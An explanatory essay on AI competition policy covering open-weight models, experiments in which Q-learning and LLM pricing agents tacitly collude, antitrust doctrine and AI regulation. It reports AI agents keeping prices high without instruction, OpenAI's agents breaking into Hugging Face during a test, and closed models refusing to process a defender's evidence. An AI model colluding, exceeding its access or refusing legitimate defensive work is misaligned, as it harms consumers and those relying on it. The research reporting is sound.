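Events since then mostly support the argument about followers. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that the model scored 57 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, about three points behind the best closed model. But a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from an Anthropic model and using restricted Nvidia chips. Moonshot had already denied distillation, and several researchers doubted it had time to do so on the scale alleged. If followers rely on distillation, a leader might slow them by restricting access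 to its model, and followers would be less certain to catch up than falling training costs suggest.

Developing a leading model is still expensive, even if imitating one is cheap. GPT-4's successor may have cost around ten times as much to train as GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib count three or four leading companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Customers who need the best model have only those few suppliers.

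Their second feature concerns data. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which makes it hard for a rival to start. AI might work similarly if more users provided more training data, and that data improved the model. But developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This depends more on well-designed problems than on records of what users typed. In 2017, Google had far more data and money than any start-up, yet OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it.

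The argument is strongest for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. A company whose agents do such work for millions of customers might learn things that a newcomer could not.

The third feature is that some market power may be useful, because the prospect of high profits can encourage innovation, as it does with patents. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt to argue that innovation is fastest when firms face some competition but can still profit from their inventions. This argument is a reason to tolerate market power for a while, but it doesn't show that the market is competitive. It also depends on competitors catching up soon enough to end the high profits.

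Recent figures on users and prices favour Goldstein and Salib overall, but not decisively. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and a month later Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, so no single company has the consumer market to itself. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. However, a monopolist whose costs fell that fast would probably cut its prices too. Leading developers' losses are also ambiguous, because they may reflect fierce competition or heavy spending now in the hope of dominating later.

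A competitive industry could still consist of very large companies. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each earn $10 trillion a year in revenue, but competition keeps their profits to about 1% of that. These companies would be immensely powerful even though none of them could overcharge its customers.

### How open weights limit prices

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host the model and sell access to it. Because they all sell the same model, customers can choose the cheapest host, which pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. The developer of a closed model then has to persuade customers that its model is worth paying more for.

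Suppose several hosts offer an open-weight model that can review a contract for 50 cents. A closed model makes fewer mistakes, which saves the customer $2 worth of a lawyer's time on each contract, so the customer would pay up to $2.50 for it. If a better open-weight model appears at the same price and the closed one saves only 40 cents' worth of time, the customer would pay at most 90 cents. The closed developer would lose most of its pricing power even though its model is still the best.

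The limit is tightest for routine work that many models do well, and loosest for tasks that no open-weight model can manage. It may tighten over time, because a task that is difficult today may be routine in a year. Customers can benefit without using an open-weight model, because the option of switching gives them bargaining power. DeepSeek's low prices were a novelty in 2024. By mid-2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, its V4 models cost a fraction of what closed developers charged.

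### Where the limit fails

Companies that host open-weight models need chips to run them. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most customers have to rent capacity from a data centre. If chips are scarce or the cloud market is concentrated, the price of using an open-weight model rises, and the profit goes to chip and cloud companies. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, warned that open weights might create the appearance of competition while a few companies still controlled most of the compute and skilled staff. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* cites a comment from civil-society groups that large cloud companies are not obliged to host open-weight models.

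So far cloud companies have had good reason to host open-weight models, because they can make money whichever model customers choose. When Meta released one in 2023, Microsoft offered it to customers despite its large investment in OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesperson said that a choice of models would help the company remain the preferred cloud for AI work.

Licences can also restrict hosting. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but a company that earns a lot by selling it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. A small user abroad might get away with ignoring this term, but a large American cloud company could not safely do so. Large hosts could do the most to bring prices down.

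Control of distribution can also weaken competition from open models, because a free model does little to hold down prices if customers never come across it. Distribution was the issue in Google's payments for default placement in search, and is again in the disputes over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone and rival chatbots on WhatsApp. If a business has built its software around a closed model, the developer can also charge it extra, up to the cost of switching.

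Finally, someone has to keep paying for new open-weight models. If hosts push the price down to the running cost, hosting does not repay the cost of training, the same problem that makes natural monopolies hard to compete in. Open-weight developers need another source of money, such as licence fees, a related business or a government. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned of "open-first, closed-later" strategies, in which companies use openness to attract developers and close their products once they dominate. Customers could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but these would soon fall behind newer models.

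### Support for open weights

The FTC's technology staff wrote favourably about open weights in a blog post on 10 July 2024. In a passage quoted by the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, they said the models had the "potential to drive innovation, reduce costs, increase consumer choice". *Comments of Andy Jung* (Jung, 2024), a statement to an FTC meeting, quotes the staff's warning that cheaper access could also help spammers and scammers. Two weeks after the post, Khan told start-up founders that open weights could free them from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers".

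The post was a non-binding staff opinion. The FTC removed it from its website in September 2025, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. The Trump administration's AI plan that year encouraged companies to publish open weights, so the removal did not mean that the government had turned against them.

In July 2026 the Trump administration was reported to be considering a ban on Chinese models. Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to the president, arguing that a ban would raise their costs and strengthen a few American suppliers. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter from 25 companies and organisations, available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to provide more compute for start-ups and researchers. It argued that open weights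 create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as models.

The original signatories of the open-weights letter included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. No original signatory sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend and Amazon signed later. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only leading developer that declined to sign.

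Many signatories had a commercial interest. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every new model that creates demand for its chips. Google and OpenAI had less obvious reasons to sign, since both depend on selling closed models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because cheaper open-weight models limit what it can charge.

In a reply published by Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban. He described open-weight models without dangerous abilities as "a public good" and agreed that they increase competition for at least some uses. He would prefer to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, act against large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

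### Competition against control

Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about safety. The more developers there are, the more a safety regulator has to inspect, and open weights add hosts and users whom nobody has to register. The letter's signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of the weights they publish. Features such as the freedom to copy, modify and host an open-weight model make it useful for competition but also hard to supervise.

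The signatories reply that relying on a few closed models would also be dangerous, because one failure or break-in could affect everyone who used them. They also argue that defenders need capable models they can run themselves. Hugging Face provided an example that same month, when it used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Leading American closed models had refused to process the evidence because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

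Amodei doubts that this holds for every danger. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. More suppliers would then help the attacker more than the defender. He wants each model tested before release to settle such questions.

Testing would allow competition among models that pass, and Amodei would exempt less capable ones, including those from start-ups and universities. But large developers could afford the tests more easily than small ones, so strict requirements might leave fewer developers competing to build the most capable models. Amodei also says that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. Otherwise a developer outside the scheme could publish an untested model that people everywhere could download.

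The same conflict arises with chips. To protect competition, the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's rivals also use. More chip suppliers would probably make computing cheaper and strengthen competition from open-weight models. But the more companies that can make advanced chips, the harder it would be to enforce Amodei's plan to keep them out of China, particularly if some of those companies are outside the reach of the United States and its allies.

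## Does antitrust law still work when AI makes a firm's decisions?

Legislators wrote antitrust law with human managers in mind. Managers who fix prices usually have to talk to their rivals, and the talks leave evidence. AI agents that set prices may be able to keep them high without exchanging messages. In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, the law professor Daniel Crane (2024) treats this as one of several ways AI will eventually make antitrust law obsolete.

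### Crane's four premises

Crane identifies four assumptions behind antitrust law. Two explain why a government would want competition: it reveals information that no planner has, and it gives companies a reason to serve their customers. The other two, that giant firms are avoidable and that enforcers can catch misconduct, must hold for the law to protect competition.

The argument about information comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that no central planner could know what millions of people wanted. Market prices bring that scattered knowledge together. Crane expects AI to learn people's preferences more directly. Disney, for example, has used infrared cameras in a 400-seat test theatre to record the audience's expressions and predict whether a film would succeed. Amazon has patented a way of shipping goods before the customer orders them. Such systems could replace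 market prices by working better than they do, even if imperfectly. However, the systems learn largely from records of what people bought at market prices, so they may depend on the markets they are supposed to replace.

A company that knows what customers want still needs an incentive to provide it. Courts mostly look at what a company did and rarely try to judge its managers' motives, because motives are hard to prove. Crane argues that the reverse is true of AI, because programmers have to write down a system's objective function, the mathematical statement of what it should maximise, but nobody can follow the steps the system takes to maximise it. A regulator who can read the objective could check whether the system is meant to benefit the public, and would no longer need competition to push it in that direction.

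Crane predicts giant firms partly because of economies of scale, but the falling cost of catching up with a leading model weakens that argument. He adds that AI could help a company expand from one industry into others. A system built to write insurance might learn to prevent fires, then to build houses and then cars, because it can find patterns these tasks share. A court could still order a break-up, but Crane thinks voters would not accept one that deprived them of better medicines or cheaper goods. But if several developers sell similar general-purpose models, many firms could expand in this way, which might increase competition.

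Finally, Crane doubts that enforcers can police misconduct by AI. By the estimates he cites, they catch fewer than a fifth of cartels even when humans run them. He also imagines a beach ice-cream machine whose AI sets prices to maximise profit, but never below the cost of making one more ice cream. Whenever another vendor arrives, the machine cuts its price almost to that cost, and eventually other vendors stop coming. US law treats low prices as predatory only if they are below cost, so the machine's owner has done nothing illegal. A human vendor could lawfully do the same, so the gap in the law already exists. AI could make it more important by finding such strategies more often.

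Crane expects antitrust law to survive for a generation or more. He thinks merger control will last longest, since companies have to notify the authorities of a large merger whatever software they use. Researchers have tested his more immediate concern, which is about collusion.

### How two sellers can collude without talking

Algorithmic collusion means that pricing software holds prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between its owners. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each can charge a high price or a low one. Each station's daily profit depends on both stations' prices.

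| | Station A's profit | Station B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the low price | $100 | $100 |
| Both charge the high price | $150 | $150 |
| A charges the low price, B the high price | $180 | $40 |

If the stations traded for only one day, each would choose the low price, because that earns more whatever the other charges. But they compete every day. If A cuts its price, it gains $30 on the first day. If B responds with the low price from then on, A loses $50 on every later day. A will keep its price high as long as it values each day's profit at 37.5% or more of the previous day's. A seller that values later profit less than this would take the $30. Neither station has to contact the other for this to work, because each can see the other's prices.

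Economists measure the result with a profit-gain index:

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the stations earn only the competitive profit and 1 if together they earn as much as a monopolist that owned both. If each station earned $140 a day, the index would be (140 − 100) ÷ (150 − 100), or 0.8.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a badly designed program might fail to find a lower price that would earn more. Economists therefore also look for a pattern of reward and punishment, in which a seller that cuts its price can expect its rival to retaliate.

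### Experiments with pricing agents

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in simple programs that use a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table of the estimated value of each price after each recent combination of prices. It tries a price, observes the profit and updates the matching entry to a weighted average of the old value and a new estimate. The new estimate is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best price in the next round. The program sometimes picks a price at random so that it keeps learning.

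The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market. The programs could not communicate and had no instruction to collude, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. When one program cut its price, the other retaliated by cutting its own, and then both gradually returned to the old price. The average index was about 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. However, the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, and few real companies could experiment with their prices that many times.

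Language models do not need such a long learning period, because they have already learned from a vast amount of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

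Small differences in the instructions had large effects on the agents' profits. In one version, agents were reminded not to undermine profitability, and they earned close to the monopoly profit. In the other, agents were told that charging less than a competitor usually sells more, and they earned an average of 28.6. The competitive profit was 22.3 and the monopoly profit 33.8, which gives an index of about 0.55. When the researchers told the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should have weakened collusion, the index was still about 0.52.

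In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment on GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had previously produced near-monopoly profits. The average profit was 27.19, an index of about 0.43. GPT-5.2 therefore colluded less than GPT-4 but still kept prices well above the competitive level.

Other recent tests suggest that collusion between language models is easy to disrupt. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, varying one feature of the market at a time. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

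| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

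Three sellers charged even more than two did, but collusion mostly disappeared with five. Using models of different sizes did not help customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Agents based on GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, so careful owners may be able to reduce the risk.

In follow-up work, Fish and colleagues found that a range of language models, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series, also tended to charge high prices, but to varying degrees. A test of one model may therefore not show how another will behave.

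These markets are simpler than real ones, where costs change and new competitors arrive. Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Keppo and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations that found pricing software raised profit margins only where every local competitor had adopted it. That fits their own finding that collusion is harder to sustain when sellers use different kinds of software. But real agents may have more ways to coordinate than simulated ones. Fish and colleagues describe an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models were allowed to communicate and used the opportunity to collude.

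### Why the law needs an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements, and the two petrol stations have not made one. Human sellers have always been free to watch a competitor's prices and respond to them. When this keeps prices high, economists call it tacit collusion, and it is generally lawful. This gap in the law mattered less when competitors found it hard to coordinate without talking. If software can coordinate this way reliably, customers could pay prices as high as a cartel would charge without any agreement that could be prosecuted.

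Crane explains the problem with four scenarios devised by the scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke.

| How the sellers use software | Would a court find an agreement? |
|---|---|
| They agree on prices and use software to carry out the plan | Probably |
| They separately hand their pricing to the same software supplier | Probably, under traditional principles |
| Each adopts its own software, knowing that it will probably keep prices high | Only by stretching current law |
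| Each tells an AI to maximise profit, and the AIs learn to keep prices high | Probably not |

Even using the same software supplier may not be enough to show that competitors broke antitrust law. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The software did not share one hotel's confidential data with another, and the plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves.

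Other parts of antitrust law do not easily fill the gap. Section 2 rarely helps, because when two competitors are equal, neither normally has a monopoly. The FTC can prohibit "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. But in 1984 an appeals court overturned an FTC order that used this power against makers of a petrol additive, whose pricing practices, though adopted separately, had made it easier to keep prices high.

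The law professor Jonathan Baker has suggested changing what counts as an agreement. A court would presume that competitors had agreed if they set prices by algorithm in several markets, could quickly match any price cut and faced little threat from newcomers. The companies could rebut this by showing that their software responded to costs and demand as it would if they competed only once. Crane thinks this might work for simple software but not for an AI whose reasoning a court cannot follow. But a court could examine the prices and costs on which Baker's test depends without understanding the software. It would have more difficulty estimating how prices would have moved in a competitive market.

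In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies not to plead ignorance: "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning may encourage companies to test their pricing agents, but prosecutors would still have to prove an agreement.

### RealPage and the new pricing laws

The best-known American case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords had supplied confidential information about their rents and leases, which RealPage used to train and run the software. This resembles the shared-supplier scenario, but here the government could also point to actual agreements, in the landlords' contracts with RealPage. The pooled data gave it a reason to think those agreements harmed competition. The government also accused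 RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software.

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The company paid no damages to the federal government and did not admit wrongdoing. The settlement has different rules for running the software and for training it. When the software recommends a rent, it may not use competitors' non-public data. RealPage may not train it on data from active leases, and CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software* reports that some data must be at least a year old. The company also cannot use geographic models that cover an area smaller than a state, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025).

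The agreement restricts people as well as software. According to the Department of Justice, RealPage must not phone or email landlords to collect market data, or host discussions among them about pricing strategies. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the terms last seven years, or four if the department decides it no longer needs to supervise the company.

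State lawsuits and a class action in Tennessee continued after the settlement, and in June 2026 a judge approved a $7 million settlement between the landlord LivCor and nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

Critics quoted by Common Dreams called the RealPage deal a sham, because landlords can fix prices with public data too. Experiments by Fish and colleagues partly support them. The AI agents they tested saw only each other's past prices and their own results, yet still kept prices high. The settlement makes it harder for one supplier to coordinate many landlords, but it would not stop separate AI agents from learning to collude by watching advertised rents.

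California and New York passed broader laws in October 2025. California's law covers every industry and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and prohibits coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes antitrust cases easier to bring under state law, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts suggesting that the defendants did not act independently. Plaintiffs must still show that an agreement is plausible, and eventually prove that it existed.

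New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, applies only to residential rents but goes further. If a landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the recommendation of software that analyses data from several owners, the law treats this as an agreement not to compete, even if the data is public. A tenant therefore does not have to find evidence that landlords talked to one another.

Both laws depend on some shared software or service. If two landlords each built their own AI agent and the agents learned to match each other's advertised rents, neither law would clearly apply.

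### Many agents in one firm, one model in many firms

In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under section 1. They share the same interests, so an agreement between them removes no competition. Crane notes that lower courts have extended the rule to sister companies and to agents with no independent interest in the plan.

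A hotel group can therefore let fifty AI agents, one for each hotel it owns, negotiate a common price list and punish any agent that undercuts it. Fifty independent owners who agreed to do the same could go to prison. Merger control might stop the group from buying the fifty hotels, but not from building them. As AI makes it easier to manage a very large company, more coordination may happen inside firms, where section 1 does not apply.

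Crane considers making the parts of a giant company compete with each other. Each unit's AI would be told to act as though the unit were independent, and the law would have to abandon the *Copperweld* rule. He is doubtful, because the units' agents might learn to collude just as those of separate companies do. Splitting up a supply chain could also raise prices. If one unit supplied chips and another sold computing, each would add its own monopoly mark-up, and customers might pay more than they would to a single monopolist.

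*Copperweld* does not protect competitors that happen to use the same model, because they have separate owners. In 2010 the Supreme Court refused to treat the 32 teams of the National Football League as one company when they licensed their trademarks together, because each team could make its own business decisions. But using the same model does not by itself amount to an agreement, so a court would look for other connections between the companies. If the model's developer combined their confidential data, the case would resemble RealPage. If they chose the model because they expected it to keep prices stable across the industry, their emails might show an agreement.

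A hosted model might also pass information between competitors if its developer trained it on their requests. Fish and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment by keeping their agents' requests out of the training data. Businesses could ask for the same protection in their contracts. Running an open-weight model avoids this risk but leaves an antitrust authority with little evidence except the firms' similar prices.

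### Could regulators control an AI's objectives?

If competition disappears, Crane would have regulators decide what a dominant company's AI should maximise. Instead of profit, it might maximise the total benefit to everyone affected, divided between shareholders, customers and workers according to a formula. For example, the AI could estimate the value of a new drug, direct the research and set a price that shared the benefit between patients and the company. EU law already uses a similar idea when it exempts agreements that give consumers a fair share of the gains.

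This might avoid a weakness of older price controls, which often guaranteed a company the same profit whether or not it improved. Crane argues that the AI would work out how to reach the objective, and that regulators could use AI to check it. But somebody would still have to choose the formula, and reasonable people disagree about how much a patient's health is worth compared with a worker's wage. The company might also control the data used to judge whether it had met its target.

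The proposal relies on the claim that an AI's objectives are easy to read. This is most nearly true of simple pricing programs, but even their objectives may not reveal much. Crane cites research in which programs that learned only from the prices they had tried tended towards monopoly prices, while programs that also took into account what other prices would have earned tended towards competitive ones. Both kinds had profit as their objective, so a regulator who read only the objective could not have told which would tend towards monopoly prices.

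No single written objective fully states what a language model agent will pursue. Fish and colleagues describe how developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text, and then to produce answers that people find satisfactory. A shopkeeper adds instructions in ordinary language, and the agent may add notes of its own. The two sets of instructions that led GPT-4 to such different prices both made long-run profit the top priority, so a regulator would probably have approved either.

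Training can also produce goals that nobody specified. A model may learn to pursue a high score in ways its developers did not intend, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the pricing experiments, the agents avoided price wars without being told to, and the researchers could not determine what in GPT-4's training had caused this. When they asked the model whether it would lead a user into collusion, its answer was no.

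The other half of Crane's claim, that an AI's steps are opaque, is also too strong for language models that write out their reasoning. When the researchers reset their simulations to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its prices rose on average by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by a similar amount. The plans therefore had some influence on the agents' prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so an inspector searching for that phrase would usually have found nothing.

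Crane also suggests approving a dominant company's AI before use and then monitoring what it does. This suits language models better than inspecting their objectives. A regulator could put a company's pricing agent in a simulated market with different competitors and measure the profit-gain index before the agent set any real prices. The regulator would need a rule for what index is too high, and US antitrust law does not have one because a high price is not illegal in itself.

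## What can sector regulators and AI laws require of a firm?

Unlike antitrust authorities, other regulators often have to approve a company's software before it is used. A company cannot sell diagnostic software in the United States or carry passengers in a driverless car in California until an agency agrees. Such rules cover an activity whatever technology the firm uses, so they applied to AI with little change. Newer laws in Europe, China and several American states apply to the companies that develop AI models. Apart from China's, these laws mostly require developers to assess risks and report what goes wrong, and do not require prior approval.

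### How regulators make firms comply

| Instrument | What the firm has to do | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Get permission for an activity and keep to the conditions | Driverless cars in California |
| Product approval | Show that a product is safe and works before selling it | Software that diagnoses eye disease |
| Duty of conduct | Behave in a specified way while operating | Companion chatbots in California must disclose that they are AI |
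| Incident report | Tell the regulator when something goes wrong | Serious incidents involving the largest models in the EU |
| Inspection or subpoena | Let officials examine its work, or hand over documents | US demands to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Fine | Pay for breaking a rule | Up to $1 million per violation of California's AI safety law |
| Liability | Compensate people it has harmed | Lawsuits over advice from chatbots |

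A permit gives a regulator the most control. The firm has to show that it can operate safely, and it starts losing income as soon as the regulator withdraws or narrows the permit. With a fine, the regulator has to prove a breach and then collect the money. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) gives the example of Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five European regulators that have no control over its operations.

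Liability depends on someone going to court. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the safety of ChatGPT, alleging negligence, deceptive practices and breaches of product liability law (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). To win on negligence, the state must prove that OpenAI was careless. A revised EU directive removes that requirement by treating AI systems as products (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026). Victims will still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive.

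Some of these rules bind whoever uses AI in a regulated activity, and others bind whoever trains the model. For example, an American bank that refuses someone a loan must give the main reasons even if it relied on another company's model, but the model's developer has no such duty. Rules on use do little about dangers that arise before anyone uses a product. OpenAI's agents, for instance, broke into Hugging Face during a test that involved no customers.

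### California's order against Waymo

Waymo, a driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, held two permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), one for driverless testing and one for deployment to the public. Under rules the DMV approved in April 2026, makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply for a deployment permit (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

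On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November the California DMV restricted both of Waymo's permits, which barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order became public six days later.

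The DMV had dealt with the same problem before. Waymo cars had entered construction zones on 18 May, and the DMV had imposed earlier restrictions. Waymo paused freeway rides, updated its software and resumed the rides in late July. A DMV spokesperson, in a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), said that these "recurring incursions" now made driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety".

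The order did not affect most of Waymo's business. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the company could still carry passengers on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week across all its markets. It could also keep testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. To resume driverless freeway service, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has not set a date for its decision.

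The restriction took effect less than a week after the first November incident, whereas the Google search case took almost five years to produce a remedy. The DMV did not have to show that anyone had been hurt or work out why the software had failed. Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but its overall safety record did not prevent the order. The DMV was concerned with a particular danger to road workers, which can be missed in an average.

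California's authority applies only within the state, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A company that runs similar software everywhere has reason to expect a fault found in one place to appear in others, and to expect lawsuits if it ignores a warning.

If the DMV loses confidence in a company altogether, it can go further and suspend the company's permits. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a Waymo competitor, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

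### Approving software that makes a diagnosis

In medicine, a company may have to prove that its software works before selling it. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first AI device authorised to screen patients for disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The company tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, and it correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild damage and 90% of those without it.

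The FDA authorised the software only for use with a particular camera, and only for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the disease it detects. A company generally needs a new review if it changes an approved device in a way that could significantly affect its safety. This is awkward for AI because developers update it often, so Congress changed the law in December 2022. If the FDA approves a company's plan for specified future changes, the company can now make them without seeking a new review each time.

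This works well for software with one task, because a trial can measure how often it is right. It is less suited to a general-purpose chatbot that can comment on a retina photograph and do many other things. The FDA decides whether software is a medical device largely by the use its maker intends. A developer that does not offer its chatbot for diagnosis may therefore need no approval, even if some patients use it that way.

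### Rules for the companies that train models

The main rules on development differ in how they select companies and in how much they can make a company pay.

| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Test for dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
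| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with more duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety plan and follow it, and report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, much as in California | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
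| China's rules on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment and file the model before launch | Fines, suspension or blacklisting |
| White House Accord | Companies that volunteer | Set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | None |

The EU and California select models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights the model uses at each step by the number of pieces of text it trains on, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text:

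6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V3 was better than GPT-4, yet by this estimate it used only a third of the compute that would meet the EU's threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold if they are capable enough. California's law gives regulators no such power, although a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

**The European Union.** Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models. The Act exempts open-source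 models from some documentation duties, but not from the duties on systemic risk.

A code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, as Özcan and colleagues note, but a developer that does not follow it has to show compliance another way. Under the code, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten.

**California and New York.** SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets each large developer write its own safety plan. The plan must explain how the company will assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company that publishes a plan and then fails to follow it breaks the law. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law in this way by releasing models without risk assessments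 it had promised to publish. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the promised assessments included ones for "loss of control".

This approach lets safety plans change as the technology does, but it could also reward a company for promising little. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies concerned. Under the EU Act, a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $600 million.

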